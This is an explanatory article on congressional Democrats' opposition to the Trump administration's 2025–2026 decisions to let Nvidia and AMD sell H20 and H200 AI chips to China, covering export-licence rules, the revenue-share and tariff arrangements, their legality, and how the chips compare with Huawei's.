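# Congressional Democrats' criticism of H20 and H200 chip sales to China

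## The chip decisions and the Democrats who opposed them

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD to sell China artificial-intelligence chips that US export rules had restricted. It first allowed the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules, and the MI308, AMD's counterpart. It later allowed the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. Senior Democrats in Congress opposed each step, arguing that the chips would strengthen China's AI industry and military, that the administration had given up a security control in exchange for trade concessions and money, and that taking the money was probably illegal.

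### How the controls and licences work

AI chips are processors, mostly graphics processing units, that carry out very large numbers of calculations in parallel. Developers link thousands of them in data centres to train AI models and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. Export rules restrict chips mainly based on how many calculations they can do per second and how fast they can move data to and from memory.

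The United States began restricting sales of the best of these chips to China in October 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the aims were to keep the American lead in advanced computing and to slow China's progress in it, including in defence and intelligence. Until then, Washington had mostly blacklisted particular firms, but the 2022 rules covered whole classes of chip for the whole country. One reason for the change was "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use. The Congressional Research Service (2020) had already noted that some experts thought this policy blurred the line between civilian and military buyers on which export controls depend.

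Nvidia responded to each export threshold by designing chips for China that stayed below it. After the 2022 rules restricted its A100 and H100 chips, the company sold China the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, extended the restrictions to those chips in October 2023. The next month Nvidia announced the H20, a modified H100 with fewer computing cores but fast memory, which suits it to inference.

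An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named foreign buyer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president authority over "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications, and BIS administers the system. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and the destination. BIS chairs the decision process, in which the Defense Department, the State Department and other agencies take part.

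The outcome then depends largely on the review policy BIS has set for that kind of item. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies deny applications by default, and some lawyers quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describe such a policy as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, the agencies weigh each application on its merits. BIS can move a product from one policy to the other by issuing a final rule, without public comment or a vote in Congress. ECRA also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, a provision that became central to the legal objections.

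### The decisions, from April 2025 to November 2026

The government first tightened its export controls. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) gave the April 9 date in its quarterly results, though some press reports put the notice in May. The company also reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. According to its regulatory filing, quoted by TipRanks (2025), the government imposed the requirement because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. AMD's MI308 came under a licence requirement as well, and sales of both chips to China effectively stopped.

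The administration reversed itself in July, and by the middle of the month Nvidia and AMD expected to resume sales, about three months after the government had stopped them. BIS issued licences in August. By August 11 it was public that, in return, each company had agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the two chips in China. The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal* quoted the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, as saying that the deal's legality and mechanics were "still being ironed out". She also said that the administration might extend the idea to other companies. Meanwhile, Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 and urged Chinese firms to avoid it.

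On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. Trump did not specify what the 25 percent was a share of. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, described it as a share of profit, while other outlets described it as a share of revenue. Nvidia still could not sell its Blackwell chips there.

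A presidential proclamation of January 14, 2026 imposed a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips, with exemptions for American data centres and many other domestic uses. Chips bound for China would go from the factories in Taiwan to the United States for testing, incur the tariff on arrival, and then be exported to China. For the H200, what press and politicians usually call the revenue share is therefore collected as an import tariff. Whether the law allows this is disputed.

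The export half of the arrangement was a BIS rule, which the agency issued on January 13 and which took effect on January 15. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and anything weaker, so long as the chip was already on commercial sale in the United States. It set two ceilings. A chip's memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and its "total processing performance", which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved, must be under 21,000. To get the more favourable review, an exporter has to certify a series of further points:

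- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal will test each shipment there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
- The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, and production for China will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The total processing performance of a given chip exported to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped of the same chip to customers in the United States since its launch.
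- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. No military end user, and no firm on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign parties, will buy them or reach them remotely.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea.
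- A buyer that rents out computing power will not hand over the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site. Even if it meets every condition, the agencies will only consider its application on the merits and may still refuse it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

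The conditions are more detailed than critics sometimes acknowledge, but some are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure memory bandwidth, and sales data can show whether a company has kept its shipments to China within the cap of half its domestic shipments. A company that had shipped a million H200s domestically could send China at most 500,000. The conditions on end use are harder to check because the exporter has to get much of its information about users from the Chinese buyer. BIS undertakes to confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, so it decides how much to check.

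The rule eases sales only to users located in China or Macau, and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. On paper, a Chinese cloud firm therefore had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. The rule also does not refer to the Chinese military companies list, the Pentagon's public list of firms it says are tied to China's military, so being on that list does not by itself rule a buyer out.

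Licences were issued, but for months almost no chips were sold. On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, while Trump was in Beijing, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared H200 licences. By then BIS had approved sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had still not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Sales needed both governments' approval, and the Chinese government held them up for the first half of the year.

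In mid-July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under China's own import licences came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November 18 Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

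A day later, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under ECRA to publish licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, roughly a quarter. Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list, were among the approved buyers.

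EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so they should be read as permissions rather than deliveries. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, so the earliest came before the January rule took effect. It is also unclear how carefully BIS vetted them. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

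### The critics and what their offices let them do

Most of the leading critics were ranking members, the senior members of the minority party on their committees. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts was the ranking member of Senate Banking and Gregory Meeks of New York of House Foreign Affairs, the committees that write export-control law. Jack Reed of Rhode Island was the top Democrat on Senate Armed Services, and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire on Senate Foreign Relations. Mark Warner of Virginia was vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware was the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence spending bills.

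Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate minority leader, gave the campaign the party leadership's backing. In 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the ranking member of the House select committee on China, which investigates and makes recommendations but does not send bills to the floor. The group changed over time. Schumer and Warner signed the August 2025 letter against the 15 percent arrangement, and the December statement against the H200 sales added names such as Andy Kim of New Jersey and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan.

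Democrats were in the minority in both chambers throughout, which limited the power of these offices. Like any member, a ranking member can write to a cabinet secretary, question officials at hearings and introduce bills. ECRA also requires the Commerce Department to hand over licensing information, including applications, when the chair or ranking member of the appropriate committee asks for it. The Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks announced that he and Warren had invoked this power over the plan to sell advanced chips to China. A legal right to records is stronger than a letter asking for an explanation, though it still depends on the department's willingness to comply.

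A ranking member has few options if the department stalls. Only the chair or a committee majority can issue a subpoena, and the majority also controls which bills come up for a vote. Senate Democrats also could not use the filibuster, the minority's usual tool, because it blocks legislation and the chip sales required none.

Some Republicans also objected. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, opposed the resumption of H20 sales in a committee letter of July 18, 2025, and Mast told a hearing in January 2026 that China would likely overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely. According to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), most Republicans avoided criticising the president's decision in public, although some were unhappy in private.

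## The objection that national security was traded for concessions and money

On July 27, 2025, about two weeks after the administration reversed itself on the H20, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They wrote little about what the chip could do. They objected that the administration had used a security control as "a bargaining chip" in trade talks with China. Two weeks later, the 15 percent charge became public, and Democrats began to object that the administration was also selling its permission.

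### The H20 and the magnets deal

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks based their argument on ECRA, in which Congress named the purposes for which the government may restrict exports. These include keeping other countries from getting items that would add significantly to their military potential and so harm American security, and significantly furthering American foreign policy or meeting international obligations. Better terms of trade are not on the list, and the two argued that using controls to get them "undermines their core purpose". But the foreign-policy clause is broader than they acknowledged. An administration could argue that making a rival release minerals that American arms makers need is foreign policy, and the passage they quoted does not forbid lifting a control as part of a bargain.

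Democrats cited the administration's own words as evidence. Lutnick had told a reporter that month that officials put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets", meaning magnets made with rare-earth metals, whose export China had restricted. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had called the H20 control "a negotiating chip" in talks in Geneva and London, and said, "They had things we wanted. We had things they wanted." These remarks left little doubt that the H20 had been part of the trade deal.

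At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on June 12, Meeks asked Kessler whether he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in trade negotiations. Kessler said he had not, and that officials based controls on national security and foreign policy. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote that Lutnick and Bessent had contradicted this sworn testimony, which slightly overstates the conflict. Kessler was explaining why his bureau imposes controls, and Bessent was describing what the administration did with one afterwards. Both could be right if the government restricted the H20 for security reasons in April and then found that Beijing would concede something to get it back. In a later letter, the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025) quoted another remark by Lutnick: "We held it up, and then, in the magnets deal with the Chinese," officials agreed to resume sales. That remark is harder to reconcile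 with Kessler's answer, although Lutnick did not say why they had held it up.

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks argued that these conflicting accounts left two possibilities. Either the April control protected the country, and the administration was now letting China have some of the most advanced AI chips on the market, or the control was a pretext, and the administration had shut a major American company out of a market to gain leverage in tariff talks. Bessent had made the second possibility more plausible by saying that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers "already have an equivalent chip", because if they did, the control had protected little.

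The administration's best defence is a middle case that the dilemma leaves out, in which a control has some security value but is worth less than what another government will give for its removal. Rare-earth magnets are used in weapons, and Krishnamoorthi and Meeks themselves described China's grip on critical minerals as "a known vulnerability" for the American defence industry. If Bessent was right about Huawei, allowing sales of a chip that Nvidia had already weakened for the Chinese market in exchange for those magnets could leave the United States safer. Fortune (2025) reported that Beijing was likewise using its rare-earth supplies to put pressure on Washington and its allies.

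This defence requires comparing the security value of the minerals with that of the export control, and Bessent's remarks include no such comparison. It also has to account for the precedent, because once Washington has traded one control for minerals, Beijing can expect to loosen another by restricting minerals again. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks also worried about allies. Washington regularly asks friendly governments to adopt matching controls, and they may doubt its sincerity if it trades away its own.

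The two congressmen also doubted that the agencies had weighed the decision. The H20 announcement came within days of a White House meeting between Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and the New York Times reported that Trump had made up his mind by the end of the hour-long meeting. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks inferred that he had not consulted the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and wrote that they no longer had confidence in the interagency process that ECRA prescribes. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the letter, because if Huang persuaded Trump in an hour, Trump was not simply carrying out a bargain made in London. The meeting may, however, have settled a concession that negotiators had already offered.

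Five Senate Democrats (Warner, Schumer, Reed, Coons and Warren) sent Lutnick their own letter on July 28. They called the reversal "an abrupt departure" from the April position and said it contradicted the administration's own AI Action Plan (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision*, 2025). They were more careful on trade than the House members. They accepted that the executive has authority to negotiate trade agreements and to protect security, but objected to it trading one off against the other without consulting Congress.

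In a letter of July 29, Jeanne Shaheen complained that the administration had eased the controls "seemingly without securing anything in return" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2025). She wrote that it might have asked for concessions on critical minerals, unfair trade practices, Beijing's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, or its involvement in fentanyl trafficking. She added that Beijing got one of its top demands on the same day that it tightened its own export controls on electric-vehicle battery technology. She asked Lutnick to explain by August 15 what the administration had sought, what it had secured, and what guardrails would keep the chips out of China's military modernisation.

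Representatives Krishnamoorthi and Meeks believed Lutnick's claim that the chips had been traded for magnets, while Shaheen saw no return at all. Taken literally, these accounts can hardly both be right. They are easier to reconcile if the magnets were no real gain, since China was only lifting mineral restrictions it had imposed itself. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks came close to saying this when they wrote of an "illusory advantage" and named the CCP as the clear winner.

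The critics differ more on principle. Near the end of their letter, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote, "Export controls are not bargaining chips," which rules out a sale whatever the United States gets in return. Shaheen's list implies that a sale might have been justified if the United States had received enough. Critics can argue both that export controls should never be traded and that, even if they could be, this was a bad deal. But they would have to choose if the administration came back with a better bargain, such as an end to Chinese help for Russia in exchange for H20s.

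### The 15 percent charge

Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Fortune that the H20 licences came out of the trade truce with Beijing and that the 15 percent payment was added as an "opportunity to raise government revenue". On that reading, the administration got both magnets from China and cash from the chipmakers in return for the same permission. Trump spoke openly about asking for the money, recalling that he told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something," in return for releasing the chips.

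The same five senators as on July 28, joined by Shaheen, wrote to Trump on August 15. They called the arrangement "in effect, a commission on a sale" of AI technology to America's main competitor, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal* (2025). Nextgov's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* reports that they asked to be told within a week who had negotiated the deal, who would assess the fee and how, where the money would go, and whether other companies could expect the same treatment. They also suggested that the fee was illegal. On September 11, Linda Sánchez of California and 14 other House Democrats wrote to Trump with a fuller legal argument.

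Their constitutional argument rests on the Export Clause, which bars the federal government from taxing goods "exported from any State". They cited United States v. IBM (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not apply a federal tax on insurance premiums to policies covering goods on their way abroad. That tax did not single out exports, so a charge that does looks harder to defend. Their statutory argument rests on Section 4815(c) of Title 50, part of ECRA, which forbids any fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

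TechTarget noted that the United States allows fees for permits and for costs associated with exports. The legal question is when such a fee becomes a tax. Vivian Dong, a former litigator at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, addressed this question in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026). She drew her test from *Trafigura Trading v. United States*, an appeals-court case. Under that test, a court asks whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the goods, and how closely it is connected with a service the government provides.

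The charge rises with the value of the sales, though BIS might do much the same work on a $10 million application as on a $1 billion one. At 15 percent, the charge is $1.5 million on the smaller sale and $150 million on the larger. At 25 percent, it is $2.5 million and $250 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) applied the 15 percent rate to the roughly $7.1 billion of H20s that Nvidia had expected to sell in a single quarter and got $1.1 billion. Reviewing licence applications cannot plausibly cost that much. By Dong's test the charge is therefore a tax, and she adds that only Congress can authorise a tax, whatever the executive calls it.

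The Export Clause argument may not cover the H20, however. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, and Nvidia could ship them to China without sending them through the United States, so they are arguably not "exported from any State". Dong concedes that some cases support this narrower reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. ECRA's fee ban has no such limit, which makes it the stronger objection to the 15 percent payment. Several former officials cited the ban in interviews for Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). A BIS official also noted that the licences did not spell out the payment. The government could therefore argue that it had attached no fee to a licence, though Trump's account of the bargain would make that argument hard to sustain.

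Sánchez and her colleagues wrote that if the chips pose an unacceptable risk, "there is no percentage of sales that can justify" taking it, and they called the arrangement a "mafia-style shake-down". Krishnamoorthi told the administration it was signalling that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the China committee, also questioned the legal basis, and warned in a statement to Axios against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses". His version of the complaint is probably the most durable, because a payment to the Treasury gives the government a financial reason to approve licences without making the chips any less useful to an army.

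### The 25 percent tariff

In August 2025, the White House was still working out the legality of the 15 percent charge. For the H200, it changed the charge to an import tariff, imposed in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. Trump said the tariff was justified because the United States makes too few semiconductors to meet its own demand and therefore depends on foreign suppliers.

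The tariff's details do not fit that justification very well. According to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a client note from the law firm White & Case, the tariff covers only chips within two narrow bands of processing performance and memory bandwidth, which the firm took to mean the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exemptions for domestic use leave little subject to the tariff except chips that enter the country for testing required by BIS and then go on to China. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund importers can normally claim on goods they re-export, which Nvidia could otherwise have tried to claim once the chips left for China.

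This design lets the government argue that it is not charging a banned fee, because formally BIS considers the licence and customs separately collects a duty on an import. Dong replies that courts look at how a tax operates in practice rather than at its label, and that this duty is a charge for using the licensing channel. The new route also weakens the government's constitutional position. H200s bound for China do leave from American soil, which largely closes the gap in the Export Clause argument made over the H20. Dong compares the tariff with the stamp tax in Thames & Mersey, where the Supreme Court struck down a tax on marine insurance for exports because insurance was an integral part of exporting. She expects the government to ask the courts to defer to it on national security, and they might.

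Testimony in December 2026 helped the critics. Huang told House members on December 1 that Trump first asked for 50 percent of H200 sales, that Huang countered with 15, and that he accepted 25 when Trump decided on it, according to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026). A figure reached by haggling is unlikely to reflect the cost of processing a licence or the size of a threat from imports. Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a slightly different account the next day. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* reports that he described Trump "casting around" and asking what an additional fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would do, with Huang explaining the commercial consequences.

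Meeks said afterwards that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). In November, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the top Democrats on the two committees that write tax law, had already accused the administration of trying "to mask an unconstitutional export tax" as a security measure, according to Common Dreams' *Top Democrats Launch Congressional Probe Into Trump-Nvidia ‘Scheme’* (2026).

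In House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Meeks also said Huang had told the committee that the administration solicited donations from Nvidia for the White House ballroom, and that Nvidia gave shortly before Trump allowed the H200 sales. The timing does not prove an exchange, but it is relevant to the 2025 warning by Sánchez and her colleagues that charging companies for permission to export "opens the door to rampant corruption".

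### What the government collected and who could sue

Nvidia never paid the 15 percent. Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall* reported that in August 2025 the company told investors that officials had expressed "an expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation, and that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reported Nvidia's position that it owed nothing until it saw "a true regulatory document". Teter confirmed in December 2026 that Nvidia had shipped few H20s and had paid no share on them. He gave the same reasons as the Democrats, that ECRA bars a fee for considering a licence and the Constitution bars export taxes. He spoke only for Nvidia, so his testimony does not show whether AMD paid.

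The 25 percent tariff, by contrast, has been in force since January 15, 2026, and Nvidia would have owed it on any H200 it imported for sale to China. The receipts were probably modest, because few H200s had reached China by July, as Quaggin reported, and sales of the chip there were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

No court appears to have ruled on either charge. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff but has little reason to sue. Huang called access to China "a big gift", valued the market at about $100 billion a year, and said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25 percent on its Blackwell chips too. Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, AI developers, and American buyers who face higher prices or longer waits.

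A plaintiff has to show a concrete injury that the unlawful act caused and that a court can remedy. These companies' injuries would come from the licences rather than the payment. Dong connects the two by citing Trump's statements, which suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without the money. But a judge could strike down the payment and leave the licences in place, which would not help a competitor. States that tax Nvidia's profits have a more direct claim because the payment itself reduces the income they can tax, although the loss stays small while few chips ship. ECRA also shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits over agency decisions. Dong thinks courts could still hear a claim that BIS had violated an explicit statutory ban or the Constitution.

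### The case restated during Xi's visit

On September 23, 2026, during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press for votes on export-control bills. Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls" and urged him to draw "a hard line" with Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Warren said Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" during the visit. She wanted Congress to set AI export policy by legislation instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and Beijing that included technology executives.

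Warren's version takes up Krishnamoorthi and Meeks's concern about Trump's hour with Huang. It also avoids the disagreement in the July 2025 letters over whether the mistake was bargaining at all or bargaining badly, because a president cannot trade away limits on any terms if Congress writes them into law.

Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, answered that the same Democrats had "stood idly by" while the Biden administration "freely let critical technologies flow overseas". He had a point about the H20, which Nvidia designed under Biden's rules and sold openly to China. Democrats who tolerated those sales in 2024 needed to explain why they objected to them in July 2025. The senators cited the Trump administration's own declaration in April that the chip was a serious security risk.

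"Freely" is wrong, however, because the controls of 2022 and 2023 restricted sales, and Trump's officials lifted the presumption of denial for the H200. The comparison with the Biden years also doesn't answer the complaint about bargaining. The chips that Nvidia sold to China in those years fell below the export thresholds of the time and needed no licence, so the government had no permission to offer Beijing in exchange for concessions or to charge Nvidia for.

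## The objection that the chips would strengthen China's AI and military

In July 2025, five Senate Democrats objected that the H20 had "demonstrated utility in advancing China's AI capabilities" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). Democrats made the same argument more forcefully in December about the much faster H200.

### The claim about the H200

Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Lutnick on December 3, 2025, in response to press reports that Trump might allow the sales (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Trump announced his decision five days later. The two senators warned that Chinese companies wanted such chips for military and surveillance technology, and that builders of data centres in China hoped to install more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem. Warren and Kim added that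 American start-ups, universities and national laboratories were competing for the same limited supply.

After Trump approved the sales, Democratic senators Shaheen, Coons, Reed, Warren, Kim, Slotkin, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Michael Bennet of Colorado issued a joint statement, which the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2025) dated December 8 and press reports dated December 9. According to Yang (2025), they called the H200 "vastly more capable than anything China can make" and said it would help China's military "make its weapons more lethal", carry out more effective cyberattacks on American businesses and infrastructure, and strengthen Chinese manufacturing.

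After the approval, Warren led a second letter to Lutnick, which Schumer, Ron Wyden of Oregon, Kim, Bennet, Tim Kaine of Virginia and Slotkin also signed. The senators asked for answers by December 19, according to Wyden's office (*Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration's Decision*, 2025).

Both letters cited Justice Department prosecutions for smuggling the chips that Trump was about to let Nvidia sell. Warren and Kim cited a November 20 case in which the department linked China's demand for the chips to "military modernization efforts" and to the design and testing of weapons of mass destruction. The second letter cited a newer case, from December 8, the day of Trump's announcement. The department said that day that it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Amo. Prosecutors described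 the chips as "the building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications". Meeks quoted the second phrase alongside ECRA's clause on other countries' military potential, Fox News reported.

This evidence embarrassed the administration more than it proved the military claim. Prosecutors have reason to stress how dangerous smuggled goods are, and they were describing what the chips can do. The December 3 letter names no Chinese weapon or military unit that runs on Nvidia hardware. The closest it comes to direct evidence is a June 2025 Reuters report in which an American official said DeepSeek was aiding China's military. The general argument is still plausible, because a data centre that trains a commercial model can also train one to find software flaws or sort surveillance images.

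Coons took this objection furthest in May 2026, when he told Lutnick that selling the H200 to "any companies in China" was a serious risk because the Communist Party and the army have so much control over private firms (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). By that reasoning, even careful vetting of buyers would not make the sales safe.

### How the chips compare

Readers can check the senators' phrase "vastly more capable" against the chip specifications in the table. The figures for Nvidia's chips are the company's published ones, while those for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip in late 2025, are outside estimates. Operations are calculations on 16-bit numbers, a format developers commonly use for AI.

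| Chip | Operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 trillion | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 trillion | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |

The H200 outperforms the Huawei chip on every measure, though "vastly" is too strong for a single chip. In the House China committee's own comparison, which Yang quotes, the H200 had 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than China's best chip. Huawei had announced newer chips for 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

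The H20 is harder to rank because it does only a fifth as many calculations per second as the Ascend 910C but moves data to and from memory 25 percent faster. Which matters more depends on whether the buyer is training a model or running one.

In training, a chip processes long stretches of text in parallel and uses each of the model's weights many times after fetching it from memory, so training time usually depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 40 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need 2.4 trillion trillion operations. At their theoretical maximum speed, a thousand H20s would take about 188 days, and a thousand H200s about 28 days. Real systems run well below the maximum, but the H200 still has a large advantage.

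Inference works differently because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the 40 billion weights fill 80 gigabytes. The H20 can read them 50 times a second and the H200 60 times, so a single user would get at most that many tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, the H20 uses less than 3 percent of its calculating power. The H200's advantage grows when a provider serves many users at once, because the chip can then use each weight it reads in the calculations for all of their requests.

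Moolenaar had made the inference argument against the H20 in a July 2025 letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He wrote that H20s had directly enabled DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Such models depend heavily on inference even during training, when they generate many trial answers for the developer's software to score. He also cited a report that Tencent had trained a large model on H20s. A company with enough slow chips can train models on them, though it costs more.

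But he was wrong to write that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, unless he meant only memory bandwidth. Bessent overstated Huawei's progress when he claimed it already had an equivalent, since Huawei's chip was better at calculation but worse at moving data.

### The case for selling

Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by telling CNBC that the chip was only Nvidia's "fourth best". By the same reasoning, the H200 became less of a concern as Nvidia began selling newer products. By November 2026, Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Moolenaar had already answered that the chip's rank among American products was "the wrong comparison", and that it should be compared with the chips China could make in quantity. Moolenaar's comparison is the better test of what a sale adds to China's capabilities, although Lutnick's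 ranking is relevant to whether the United States keeps its lead.

In December the White House made a stronger version of Bessent's claim. According to a press report that Moolenaar quoted in a letter of December 12, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP, officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72 system, which uses Blackwell chips. Huawei's system has 384 chips and Nvidia's has 72, so Huawei needed more than five times as many to match Nvidia. This approach requires plenty of electricity and plenty of chips, and Kessler had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, enough for roughly 520 CloudMatrix systems. Equal performance per system is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power China has in total. Officials also considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity,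 and their case depended on that capacity growing quickly.

Nvidia's main argument is that if Chinese AI researchers cannot buy American chips, they will improve the software for Huawei's, and Huawei will then have a complete system to sell to the rest of the world. AI developers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. Huang has often said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Lutnick put the argument more crudely, saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

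Warner accepted much of this reasoning. His December 9 statement, *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), does not mention China's military. He said the competition would come down to "whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally, as NVIDIA has acknowledged". He complained that a "haphazard and transactional" administration had no strategy for winning it in chips, software tools or cloud services.

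Warner's objection differs from the one in the joint statement, which he did not sign. The eight senators wanted to deny China computing power, and in their view each H200 sold there does some harm. In Warner's view, a sale could be sensible if it were part of a plan to keep developers on American hardware, but he did not say what such a plan would allow.

In his July letter, Moolenaar wanted the Commerce Department to set its limit at "a slight technical improvement over current Chinese chip capability" and to raise it as Chinese chips improved. Chinese companies would then have a reason to keep buying American chips but would gain little from each one. The H200 looks too strong for that rule because it has a third more processing power and 50% more bandwidth than current Chinese chips. Moolenaar also pointed out that American chips could help Chinese companies train free models that spread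 around the world, as DeepSeek's had. The United States might then keep its share of the chip market but lose share in AI models.

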